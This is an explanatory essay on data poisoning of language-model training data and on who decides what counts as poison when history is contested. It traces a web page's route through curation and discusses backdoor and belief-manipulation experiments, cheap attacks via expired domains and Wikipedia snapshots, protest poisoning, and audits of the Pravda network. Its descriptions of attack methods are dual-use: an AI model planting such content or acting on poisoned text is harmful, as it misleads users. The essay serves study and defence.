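# Who decides what counts as poisoning when contested training data is curated

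## What is data poisoning, and how does a text reach a model?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns by predicting text piece by piece. Its developer assembles this text into a training corpus, which often runs to trillions of words. Much of the corpus comes from public web pages, which anyone can write. Data poisoning means placing text in a corpus to change how the resulting model behaves. Developers try to keep such text out, along with spam, duplicates and gibberish. This is part of curation, which means selecting, removing, weighting or rewriting text before training. Hardly anyone cares who filters out spam, but it matters a good deal who curates text about a disputed war, famine or election, because each removal also affects which account of events the model learns, and there is no neutral list of which accounts count as corrupt.

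### From a web page to a model

In an invented example, a retired schoolteacher publishes an essay on her own website. Using parish registers, she argues that a famine in her province eighty years ago killed three times as many people as the official history records. Her government calls the essay foreign propaganda. Two academic historians think the registers are genuine but her arithmetic is shaky. The route her essay follows below is mostly the one that web text took into Olmo 3, a model developed by the Allen Institute for AI. The developer's paper, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes the data pipeline step by step.

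At first, the teacher or the company that hosts her site can delete the essay. Either can also post a robots.txt file to ask automated visitors to stay away. Common Crawl, the non-profit archive of web pages from which many training corpora start, honors these requests. Even without such a file, the archive may miss her essay. Its crawler fetches about three billion pages per cycle, out of more than a trillion addresses on its list, and gives priority to those closest to the core of the web's network of links. A teacher's personal site is far from that core. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently asked questions*, the archive usually keeps only a random subset of pages even from the sites it visits. Her essay may well be left out because her site is obscure, before anyone has judged her argument.

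Lawyers can also take a site out of the archive before any developer sees it. In a mailing-list thread, *Inquiry Regarding Missing Websites in Common Crawl* (2025), Greg Lindahl, answering for the archive, wrote that outsiders do not directly see which publishers have sent letters telling it to stop crawling, though the archive does run a notice scheme that alerts users of its data to material whose owners have asked for exclusion. Withdrawing a page after the crawl is harder, because the archive's files cannot change once written. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*, the archive responds to a removal request by leaving the addresses out of later crawls and hiding them from its public search tools, but it does not edit what it has already published. *The Atlantic* accused the organisation of misleading publishers about its activities, which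 Common Crawl denies. If the schoolteacher corrects her figures next year, the uncorrected version will stay in the older files.

From here on, the developer controls the process. The first step is text extraction, which removes a page's code, menus and advertisements. The choice of tool affects how much text remains. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) compared two methods on the same crawls. Taking all the text on each page yielded about 100 billion tokens per crawl (a token is a word or a fragment of one), while a tool designed to extract only the main body yielded 45 billion. The developer's choice of tool therefore determines whether the teacher's footnotes are kept.

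The text next goes through filters that take little compute. The Olmo 3 team started with 252.6 billion documents. They dropped pages on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and every page that a small language detector did not mark as English. That left 38.8 billion. If the schoolteacher wrote her essay in her own language, the language filter would remove it regardless of what it claimed about the famine.

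Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, took the pool from 38.8 billion documents to 9.7 billion. The rules for what to keep can favour one side of a dispute, though none was written with politics in mind. If an exile newspaper reprints the essay and a government site then reposts it under a short hostile preface, the version with the preface could displace the original, because the *Olmo 3* procedure keeps the most recently crawled of several nearly identical pages. *CORTEX* (2026) describes another web corpus, built by keeping the earliest of several exact copies. The Portuguese team removed duplicates only within each crawl, so copies from different months could all stay. Olmo 3's developers also cut long passages that recur across documents, preserving at least one occurrence of each. A lengthy quotation from an official report could therefore survive elsewhere but vanish from the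 teacher's essay, leaving her rebuttal without the passage it answers.

The developers sort the surviving pages into 24 topics and score them with a quality classifier, a small model that rates pages by their similarity to chosen examples of good text. The score determines whether a page is kept and how many times it is repeated. In one example the developers give, the bottom 40% of pages are removed and the top 5% appear seven times. The developers then set the balance between topics by training many tiny models on different mixtures and seeing which mixtures did best on a set of test tasks. The winning mixture sharply raised the share of science, mathematics and software, which leaves less room for other subjects, including provincial famines. Much of this work is routine. For example, the Wikipedia text in the corpus dates from March 2023, so that source lacks a correction that Wikipedia's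 editors made to the famine's article in 2024.

After deduplication, fewer than 4% of the original documents remained. If the essay is among them and is picked in the final sampling, it goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the text of the corpus. Each passage slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Once pretraining is over, dropping the essay from the corpus no longer changes the model. In post-training, the later stages that teach the model to follow instructions and prefer some answers to others, the developer can still train it to give the official death toll, mention both figures, or avoid the subject. This teaches the model how to answer, on top of whatever it has already absorbed.

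### What security researchers mean by poisoning

The standard vocabulary for attacks comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its current taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines poisoning attacks as those in which an adversary interferes with a model during its training stage. In data poisoning, the adversary controls part of the training data. The definition requires an adversary, but it doesn't require the data to be false. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), makes explicit that poisoning is deliberate and that the poisoner intends to manipulate the model. A corpus full of honest mistakes is therefore bad but not poisoned.

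Poisoners want different things, and for contested history the differences matter more than the technique.

Some poisoners want to make the model worse overall. For example, Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, offers website owners a stream of text to feed to AI crawlers, mainly computer code with errors in it. According to Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, the organisers openly call machine intelligence a threat to the human species on their website and say they want to damage it. It is unclear how well this works, since developers may be able to filter out the bad code.

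Some attackers want to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The model otherwise behaves normally, so the backdoor is hard to find by ordinary testing. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoors planted by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text survived post-training on clean data.

The remaining aim is belief manipulation, which means making a model favour a claim or a side in ordinary use, with no trigger. The term comes from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* by Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024). They pointed out that belief manipulation reaches every user who asks about the subject, while a backdoor affects only conversations that contain the trigger. The nearest heading in the NIST taxonomy is targeted poisoning, which changes a model's behaviour on particular queries.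 Zhang and colleagues trained models of up to seven billion parameters from scratch, with planted text making up 0.1% of the corpus. For the belief experiment, they planted a preferred answer to each of 50 factual comparisons and 50 product comparisons. The effect was still measurable after post-training. One poisoned model answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

For the factual comparisons in that experiment, the researchers always planted the wrong answer, an error anyone can check in an atlas. For products such as printers, they chose the favourite at random because there is no reference work that settles which is better. Half of the planted beliefs therefore could not be shown to be errors, and they counted as poison because somebody had planted them to influence the model.

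Of these aims, only belief manipulation raises the question of contested truth, because the damage from the others can be described without taking a side. The schoolteacher and her government disagree about the famine, but both would recognise broken code, and neither wants a model that obeys a stranger's secret trigger. With belief manipulation, the damage is that the model leans towards one account, but a model may also do this innocently, because more people wrote in favour of that account, or they wrote better, or it is correct. A planted essay can also be identical, word for word, to a sincere one.

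A developer could treat text as poison only when it is false, and this would work for claims about the area of Texas. But to apply the rule to the death toll of a famine with incomplete registers, the developer would first have to settle the historical dispute. Falsehood is also a poor marker of attack, because sincere people often publish false claims and a competent propagandist can achieve a lot by selecting and repeating true statements.

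### Training and retrieval

A text can also reach a chatbot's answer without being used in training. Many systems use retrieval, which means that when a user asks a question, the system looks up web pages or other documents and gives them to the model along with the question. News stories about "poisoned" AI often confuse this route with training. For example, AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (August 2026) reported that coordinated false posts had once caused an AI search summary to include the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries generally draw on pages fetched at the time of the question, so that episode is probably weak evidence of what any model learned in training.

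The routes differ most in how easily an operator can undo a mistake. Vassilev and colleagues note that retrieval lets an operator change the information a system can draw on without retraining the model. If the operator removes a site from the index, the next answer will not use it, and the operator can restore the site if the decision was wrong. Text that a model has learned in training is harder to remove, and researchers call the attempt "unlearning". Exact unlearning means retraining the model from the beginning or from a saved earlier state. This can take a lot of computing, since developing the base model, the version that exists before post-training, used over 90% of all the computing behind Olmo 3. Approximate unlearning adjusts the parameters to try to cancel the influence of the unwanted text, which takes less computing but gives weaker guarantees. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning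 Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, judges unlearning and the other after-the-fact remedies to be immature and costly.

That gives developers a reason to filter hard beforehand, since a planted text that slips through will stay until the next model. But a wrongful exclusion lasts just as long. If a filter wrongly discards the schoolteacher's essay, the model will not learn her argument from it, and retrieval can bring the essay back only when a search happens to find it. This error is also much harder to notice, because readers may see a planted claim in an answer and object to it, while nothing in the answer shows them that an argument is missing.

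### The 2023 demonstrations, and a missing standard

For years, poisoning researchers assumed that an attacker could get text or images into a corpus and studied only the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that the assumption held by describing two weaknesses. The first was that some large collections of captioned images were distributed as lists of web addresses, and some of the domains on those lists had expired. A new owner of those domains could serve different pictures to everyone who downloaded the collection later. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two well-known collections. The second was that corpus builders use periodic snapshots of Wikipedia. Volunteers may revert a malicious edit within minutes, but if the snapshot is taken before they do, the edit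 remains in it.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of either kind at the time. They warned the maintainers of all ten collections they had studied, and six adopted integrity checks. They also notified Wikipedia. An integrity check works well against swapped pictures because it compares the file a user downloads with a fingerprint of the file the maintainer originally indexed. For both weaknesses, someone had already decided what the right content was. The maintainer had indexed a particular image, and Wikipedia's editors had removed the bad edit, so the defender only had to make sure that the corpus matched those decisions.

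The schoolteacher's page would pass every such check, because it is authentic, sits on her own domain, and reads exactly as she intended. Deciding whether it is poison requires a different standard, and the security definition supplies one. In the NIST taxonomy, an attacker who violates a system's integrity forces it to "misperform against its intended objectives" and to serve the attacker's objectives instead. This standard is easy to apply to a bank's fraud detector, because everyone knows the bank wants to catch fraud. A general-purpose chatbot also has an owner, but it is unclear what its intended objectives are on the subject of a famine.

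Taken literally, the definition gives odd results. If admirers of the essay repost it a thousand times so that models will learn its figure, they may well be poisoners, even if the figure is right. If the company that owns the model drops the essay to please the writer's government, nobody has poisoned anything, because an owner cannot subvert its own purposes. The Poison Fountain activists are plainly attackers, but they would answer that the owners' purposes deserve to fail. Hershkovitz, whose study had support from Israel's cyber directorate and defence ministry, treats poisoning as a matter of who controls the knowledge in "our systems". Here "our" refers to a nation, another kind of owner, whose purposes a company or a foreign user may not share. It is therefore unclear whose purposes set the standard when a developer, a ministry or a rival calls a text about the past poison.

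## When is a text an attack, and when is it dissent or scholarship?

One way to avoid deciding whose purposes count is to look for features that anyone could check, whatever they think about the famine. The six obvious candidates are an intent to change a model, a concealed author, coordination between authors, falsity, high volume, and a hidden trigger. All six occur in real attacks, but many attacks lack several of them, and the first five are also common in ordinary publishing.

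### Six marks

Security researchers build intent into their definition of poisoning, but looser definitions leave it out. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, points out that one definition covers any manipulation through contaminated training data or security holes and doesn't mention motive. Relying on intent is difficult because many people now write to influence chatbots, and many of them are just selling something. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported that peptide companies were spamming a Reddit forum for "biohackers" for this purpose. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the same activity might be poisoning or a brand campaign, depending on your perspective. Others have better motives. A historian may put a corrected death toll on a free website so that chatbots stop repeating the old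 one, and it would be strange to call that an attack. The text alone also doesn't reliably show intent, so an investigator usually has to infer it from other evidence.

A concealed author is weaker evidence still. The authors of the *Federalist Papers* signed themselves "Publius", and people who criticise a dictatorship from inside it have stronger reasons to hide. Meanwhile, some people who plant falsehoods do it on their own websites. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing an article about which technology reporters were best at eating hot dogs. It was all invented, including the South Dakota championship that put the journalist in first place. Less than a day later, leading chatbots were repeating the ranking. (Training a model takes far longer than that, so the chatbots must have retrieved the page, whatever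 Schneier's title suggests.)

The hot-dog article had no coordination or volume behind it either, while both are normal in journalism and politics. A news agency's report of an earthquake can appear on hundreds of sites within an hour, and historians coordinate when they sign an open letter.

Falsity is no better alone. Apart from honest mistakes, it would catch novels and satire, which are full of deliberate falsehood.

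A hidden trigger is the closest thing to sufficient evidence of an attack. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to publish pages in which the same meaningless string of characters always precedes the same odd behaviour, though security researchers do print examples in their papers. But looking for triggers doesn't help with contested history, because belief manipulation needs no trigger.

### Which combinations do better

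Concealment, coordination and volume are more informative together than separately, because they can show that one operator is posing as many independent people. Readers reasonably treat a claim's appearance on two hundred sites as evidence for it, since two hundred separate publishers seem to have found it credible. If one company runs all the sites, that evidence is fake even if the claim is true. An investigator can often establish that one company runs them from domain registrations, shared servers and recycled bylines, without judging the claim.

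A false claim is also stronger evidence of an attack when the author had good reason to know it was false. Someone who presents a document as genuine after several warnings that it is forged has done something worse than make a mistake. Here too, the investigator can examine how the author handled the evidence without settling the larger historical dispute.

The table shows how the six single marks apply to five kinds of author.

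| Case | Intent to change a model | Concealed author | Coordination | Falsity | Volume | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historian who revises a death toll | rarely | no | rarely | disputed | no | no |
| Holocaust denier | rarely | rarely | sometimes | yes | sometimes | no |
| Pseudonymous dissident network | possibly | yes | yes | disputed | some | no |
| Spam network with true articles | sometimes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
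| People who poison in protest | yes | partly | often | usually | varies | rarely |

A crude filter that counted marks would give the dissidents a higher score than the denier.

### The historian and the denier

A historian who revises a death toll and a denier who minimises one can both write that the accepted number is wrong. An English libel case shows how to tell them apart. In *Denying the Holocaust*, the American historian Deborah Lipstadt described David Irving, whose more than 30 books are mostly about the Second World War, as a denier who bent evidence to fit his politics. In 1996 he sued her and her publisher, Penguin, in England, where libel law favours the person suing, according to HDOT, an online archive of the trial. Lipstadt and Penguin had to prove that what she had written was substantially true.

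In *Irving v. Penguin Books Limited*, Mr Justice Gray (2000) said at the outset that he would make no findings about what happened under the Nazis, which was a task for historians. His own task was to assess how Irving had treated the available evidence. He asked first whether Irving had misrepresented it, and then whether Irving had done so deliberately or had only made the kind of mistakes that all historians make.

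Part of the case concerned the death toll from the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. Irving had relied on a forged German order of the day, which suggested that the bombing might have killed as many as 250,000 people. He had called the document "spurious" in 1963, before he had seen a copy. When he obtained one the next year, the Dresden archivist warned him that it was fake, and the man it came from told him that he could not vouch for it. Irving still printed it in a 1966 edition of his book without expressing any doubt about it. Genuine official reports later put the number of dead at about 25,000. Gray gave Irving credit for writing to *The Times* about the new figure, but Irving was still claiming 100,000 or more in the 1990s. Gray concluded that no responsible historian would have made such estimates on so little evidence. He also wrote that the evidence put the true toll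 at between 25,000 and 30,000. Gray had conceded that the line between judging a historian and judging history might be a fine one, and this statement comes very close to a finding about the past.

Gray looked at the pattern of the distortions to decide whether they were deliberate. Honest errors should fall in different directions, but he had seen no instance in which Irving's errors made Hitler look worse. Even the Dresden figure fitted the pattern, because it allowed Irving to compare the victims of Allied bombing with the Jews killed in the camps. Irving also applied double standards to documents and witnesses. He disputed authentic documents that didn't suit him while relying on a forged one that did. His explanations in court were often weak. For example, he said that he had left out some testimony from Hitler's 1924 trial because it was too long, but it ran to no more than five pages.

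Gray also treated Irving's speeches, racism and far-right associates as evidence of motive. A developer should be very careful about copying this part of the method, since anyone who starts from an author's politics can find bad faith almost anywhere. When Irving sought permission to appeal, Lord Justice Pill, giving the Court of Appeal's judgment, agreed with Irving's barrister that no motive, however unattractive, could have won the case for the defendants if they had failed to show that Irving mishandled the evidence.

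The same reasoning protects honest revision. Irving's barrister pointed out that a plaque at Auschwitz gave the number of dead as four million until 1990, and that the current estimate is much lower. Historians generally put it at about 1.1 million. The scholars who first argued for a lower figure were contradicting an official memorial and moving the toll in the direction deniers like. A filter based on conclusions would have treated those scholars and Irving alike, and one that used the plaque as its standard of truth would have kept the wrong number.

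Pill and his colleagues also accepted that the defendants had to show that nobody could honestly have held Irving's views on the evidence available at the time, not just that the weight of evidence was against him. That test leaves room for views that later turn out to be wrong, clearly including the schoolteacher's, which rest on genuine registers and shaky arithmetic. It would count against her if she kept publishing the same total after the two academic historians had shown her the mistake, because the judges expected a reputable historian to consider new material. A corpus built from older crawls may not show whether she kept publishing it.

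No developer could apply this method to billions of pages. The trial took two months and dealt with one author, who was there to answer questions, and the judgment runs to 350 pages in book form. Gray's findings also varied across Irving's work. He rejected some of the accusations about Irving's statistics, and he praised Irving's military history for thorough research that had uncovered unknown documents. A blocklist can't make these distinctions because it drops whole sites.

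Denial of this kind is also not usually poisoning. Irving wrote his Dresden book, published in 1963, to persuade readers. A developer has a good reason to leave it out of a corpus, since it misuses evidence, but this is a judgement about reliability. The developer should call it that, because an author can answer a charge of misusing evidence by producing the evidence, while a charge of attacking a model depends on intentions, which are much harder to prove or disprove.

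### Dissidents and spammers

Suppose thirty of the schoolteacher's former pupils decide to support her. Each photographs the registers of a different parish and publishes the pictures under an invented name. They agree by encrypted message to post on the same morning, so that the police cannot stop the rest by arresting the first. Several use the same introductory paragraph, which one pupil wrote for everybody. To an outsider, the new accounts, false names, simultaneous posts and repeated phrases look like an influence operation. The government says the pupils are running one, and the observations it cites are all accurate.

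Suppose also that a marketing firm runs 400 websites that copy news agency reports word for word, including reports on the anniversary of the famine. All the articles are true. The firm wants advertising income and has never thought about language models.

The pupils and the firm both conceal authorship and coordinate, so those marks can't separate the two cases, but asking whether one operator is posing as many people can. Thirty pupils writing under false names are still thirty witnesses, each with separate evidence, while the firm is one publisher posing as 400 newsrooms.

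But it only works for someone who knows the facts. To confirm that the pupils are thirty people, an investigator would need a list of their identities, which the police would also want. Some pupils may also keep a second account in case the first disappears, which would inflate their apparent number. Testing what they have published is probably safer. A historian can compare the photographed registers with one another and with surviving archives without knowing who took the photographs. But each case takes skilled work, and a developer is unlikely to pay for it unless somebody complains.

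The spam sites are easier because a developer can deal with them without asking about motive. Deduplication removes 399 of 400 identical articles because they are copies, whoever made them. This becomes harder if the firm paraphrases or translates the articles. It also becomes harder if the firm republishes only reports that quote the official death toll, because the collection then misleads even though every article in it is true.

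If a ministry pays for that selection so that chatbots will learn the official figure, the 400 sites become a case of belief manipulation in the full security sense. (Researchers suspect something similar of the Pravda network, a large group of sites that republish pro-Kremlin material.) Intent matters a great deal for blame, but it doesn't change the damage, because the text on the 400 sites and its effect on a model are the same as before. A developer who mainly wants a balanced corpus could limit how much any one operator contributes and leave the question of guilt to journalists and courts.

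### Poisoning as protest

People who poison data in protest are easier to classify because they often announce what they are doing. The best-known tool is Nightshade, which artists use to slightly change the pixels in their own pictures before posting them online. A person still sees a dog in an altered picture of a dog, but an image generator trained on enough such pictures learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of something else, such as a cat. Users who then ask it for a dog get a distorted one. The damage centres on the chosen words, and the rest of the model may work much as before.

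*Nightshade* (2023), the paper that introduced the tool, says such tools might encourage model trainers and content owners to negotiate licences, which is a fairly modest aim. A company that takes an artist's pictures without asking risks damaging its model, but it can get clean files by paying the artist. T.J. Thomson, who researches visual communication, compares data poisoning to the make-up patterns artists devised to defeat facial recognition, and suggests seeing it as a response to an intrusion on the moral rights of artists and users.

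Poisoning training data with text requires no special tool. The Reddit group r/poisonai (AdNews calls it r/poison) started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. In June its members spread a story that Donald Trump had died of rabies after a bite from Vice President JD Vance. One post gave Vance's age as 205 and said Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had vouched for the bite's safety, citing an article he had written in red crayon on a Waffle House colouring sheet.

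For a time, the AI-written summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo reported the death as fact. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the summary cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 alongside an unrelated ABC News report. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) describes WKNA49 as a fake news site that seems to run largely on AI and had picked up the group's story. The joke therefore appeared to have independent confirmation, possibly without anyone planning it. In *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, Dellinger (2026) blamed the result partly on a coordinated attack and partly on the AI's poor handling of multiple sources.

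DuckDuckGo said that its system had been "deliberately tricked" and corrected the answer. Reddit took no action against the group and told AdNews that the content was "clearly satire". Both descriptions seem right. Reddit's policy concerns content that misleads people, and nobody who reads about the red crayon is likely to be misled. The post became an attack when DuckDuckGo's system summarised it, because users there saw a plain statement that the president had died.

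In an article republished by Stuff (2026), three Monash University academics make a case for treating poisoning as civil disobedience. They place it in a tradition of workplace sabotage that includes hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls. They argue that if AI companies, with state approval, damage people's privacy, copyright or work, poisoning may be a justified way to resist, even where it is illegal. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who saw civil disobedience as a stabilising device in a constitutional system.

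However, Rawls required civil disobedience to be public and expected those who engage in it to accept the legal consequences. Poison Fountain, the project that feeds faulty code to AI crawlers, only partly meets these conditions. It is open about its aim, but its participants, who reportedly work for major US AI companies, are anonymous, and website owners are supposed to hide the links to the poisoned material, as Landymore describes.

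The more serious objection is that poisoning can harm people other than the AI companies it targets, such as someone who asks a search engine whether the president has died. The academics in Stuff raise this problem themselves, noting that users trust AI systems too much and that poisoning may therefore add to the harms it is meant to resist. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of "collateral damage" in its headline, and Wilkowski doubts that such methods count as resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

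The objection is stronger against some methods than others. Nightshade affects only companies that train on the altered pictures and the people who use their generators, who get bad images. False news about a death, or faulty code in a program that somebody relies on, can hurt people outside the dispute. The protesters can reply that a model which repeats a story about a 205-year-old vice president was already unsafe to trust, and that it is better to find this out through a joke. That is a reasonable defence of a few demonstrations, but it does little to justify trying to make models unreliable for everyone.

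A developer can filter out the rabies posts without losing anyone's account of history or having to decide whether the protest is justified. But according to AdNews, the group also presents itself as a place to debate AI scrapers. A rule that blocked the whole forum would remove the protesters' arguments along with their fabrications.

### Is removal a form of narrative power?

A critic of curation may accept all these distinctions and still object to the removals. The argument runs as follows:

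1. Models influence what people believe.
2. The mix of text used in training influences models.
3. Removing text changes the mix.
4. The standard for removal is not purely technical.

If all four premises hold, a developer who removes text about a disputed event has some power over which account of it people come to believe, and uses that power according to a standard that reflects somebody's values. This is usually called narrative power.

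The first premise may exaggerate how far people rely on chatbots. Ford told AdNews that he did not know how much AI would affect political debate, and he expected people to rely on it less as a source of information. He also thought any effect would be hard to measure amid the disinformation humans already produce. His doubts are fair for national politics, where most people already have opinions and hear from many other sources, but they are less convincing for a provincial famine. Someone who has never heard of the famine, asks a chatbot about it once and looks no further has no other information to compare with the answer.

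In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, planted answers still had an effect after post-training, which supports the second premise. The best objection is that developers have stronger tools than the training mix, in post-training and retrieval, so removing any particular essay may matter little. But the developer keeps its power, because it also chooses the post-training examples and the search system. And post-training can only correct answers that somebody thought to check, so on obscure subjects the model mostly has what it absorbed in pretraining.

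The third premise is simple arithmetic, but the change may be too small to matter. If a developer removed all of Irving's books, a model would still learn what he claimed, because Gray's judgment and the historians who refute him describe his claims at length. Judging by the Olmo 3 figures, ordinary filters for length, language and repetition also seem to remove far more text than any search for propaganda. But the schoolteacher has no famous critics to preserve her argument, so removing her essay could remove the argument entirely. The premise therefore matters most for claims with few independent sources, which is how new scholarship usually starts. If ordinary filters remove most of the text, that is a reason to examine them too.

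The fourth premise is the one that defenders of curation can answer best. Deceit and coordination are questions of fact, such as whether one firm registered all 400 domains. The Dresden document was a forgery whatever anyone thinks of the Allied bombing. A court can establish even deliberate distortion, as Irving's case showed. A developer who removes text only for proven deceit is therefore not simply imposing a view of history.

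This reply refutes the lazy version of the premise, that every removal is just politics, but facts about deceit don't settle which kinds of deceit should count or where to look for them. A rule against using false names and coordinating would exclude the thirty pupils, who do both, but spare a ministry that publishes falsehoods under its own name. A developer who investigates only networks linked to rival states may be right about every one of them and still tilt the corpus, because similar networks on its own side stay in.

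Keeping all contested text is also a choice that favors some sources over others, although people often conclude from this argument that developers should leave such text alone. Suppose the ministry puts the official death toll on 400 sites in 400 different wordings, and the schoolteacher publishes one essay. A developer who removes nothing trains the model on the ministry's figure 400 times as often as on hers. The critic can correctly answer that no single company picked that ratio, but the ministry did. If the developer instead limits how much any one publisher can contribute, the two figures appear about equally often, and the developer has decided that the schoolteacher's parish registers deserve as much weight as the government's official history.

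## Does planted propaganda reach training data and change models?

The ministry with 400 websites is hypothetical, but the Pravda network is a real group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites that publish in dozens of languages. Several research groups think its operators are writing for language models rather than for people. To change what a model has learned about the war in Ukraine, the network's text would have to get into the archives that developers use, pass their filters, and still have an effect after post-training. The text is certainly in the archives, but the evidence on the other two steps comes mostly from other texts and from small experimental models. That evidence is less alarming than the headlines about the network.

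### The network and its missing readers

Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed the Pravda network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, describes the network in detail in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The Pravda sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that they published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Very few people read them. One of the English-language sites had 955 visitors a month, and the network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers.

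The American Sunlight Project concluded that the sites were probably meant for machines. It used the term "LLM grooming" for publishing large amounts of text online so that language models will absorb or cite it. That is a reasonable guess, but a network without readers may also just be failing, or its operators may be paid by the article. The most direct evidence of intent is a January 2025 talk in Moscow by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda there. He said that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI", but he was promoting his own methods and had reason to exaggerate.

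### Why the audits disagree

In its March 2025 report, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It asked each chatbot about each story in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the story was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48%, and gave no useful answer in 18%.

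A few weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and two colleagues got a far lower figure. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), they asked four chatbots the same 13 questions, four times each in Manchester and four times each in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim. Separately, 8% cited a Pravda site, and most of those answers cast doubt on the claim or rejected it.

Much of the gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. Both teams used a false story that the Ukrainian president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, which was never available in Ukraine. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots explained why. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it and requested a yes or no answer. To answer correctly, a chatbot had to reject the premise of NewsGuard's question but could simply say no to the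 other.

The scoring differed too. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it included a caveat, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They accuse NewsGuard of mixing up repeated claims with flagged ones, of choosing obscure prompts designed to get round safeguards, and of not publishing the full set. The first charge is only partly fair, since NewsGuard did count outright debunks separately. The second matters more, because a third of NewsGuard's prompts were written as if by a user who wanted misinformation. The resulting 33% comes from a kind of stress test, but many people have read it as the rate at which ordinary users encounter Russian propaganda.

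Later audits widened the range of estimates further. For the largest, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) built a system that automatically generated questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Under 10% of answers to questions drawn from propaganda agreed with the Kremlin's narrative, and the rate was even lower for questions drawn from ordinary news.

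*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index, tested two models only on stories that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets have barely covered, such as the supposed capture of a village called Volnoye. Both models repeated such claims about 70% of the time, but an answer could count as repeating a claim even if it attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry and added a warning. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Mistral Large presented it as true in 48% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28%.

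A study by the think tank Demos found an intermediate rate. Roughly one answer in six supported or amplified claims from a Russian outlet under EU sanctions, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news story about the study.

| Audit | What the questions were about | Chatbots | Answers | Share repeating or supporting the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories, each asked in three styles | 10 | 450 | 33% |
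| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 claims, asked as yes-or-no questions | 4 | 416 | 5% |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA, July 2026 | claims from one sanctioned outlet | 5 | 3,000 | about 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | stories with little or no mainstream coverage | 2 | 256 | about 70% |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | 5 | nearly 90,000 | under 10% |

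These rates can all be correct, because each describes a different set of questions. Greene and Shapiro's figure is the best guide for someone who asks a chatbot ordinary questions about the war. Results from small audits also vary by chance. When GDI's researchers asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, its answers ranged from finding no evidence of the capture to stating it as a fact. Chatbots may also have improved since early 2025. The American broadcaster NPR ran a new test with NewsGuard in August 2026, and Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.

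### Gaps in reliable coverage

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations they found to data voids rather than to grooming. Data voids are topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so a chatbot searching the web has only poor sources to choose from. All 34 citations came from narrow questions. Fourteen came from questions based on the stories NewsGuard had used, and 20 from questions modelled on details found only in Pravda articles, such as the number of alleged Pentagon laboratories in Armenia. Their three broad questions, including whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced none. They argue that if grooming had worked, the citations would have appeared across all kinds of question.

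This is good evidence against a general effect, but the two explanations can both be true. A data void explains why a chatbot used a Pravda page, but someone still had to put the page there. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids but doubt that this one does, because its sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. They are probably right about the aim, but bulk translation will still fill many voids by accident, and a person asking about Armenian laboratories gets the same answer whether or not the network meant to fill that void.

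About two-thirds of the answers in the study that supported a false claim came from Google's Gemini, yet Gemini never cited a Pravda site. It may have relied on other websites, on its training data, or on no source at all, and the study could not distinguish between these possibilities.

Blocking the network may not help much because, according to NewsGuard, the stories start elsewhere, so a chatbot can pick them up from the original source. GDI's researchers tested Claude with and without a list of 191 excluded sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. But the answers agreed with the contested claims about as often in both conditions (10 of 34 in one and 13 in the other), though the sample was too small to detect a small difference.

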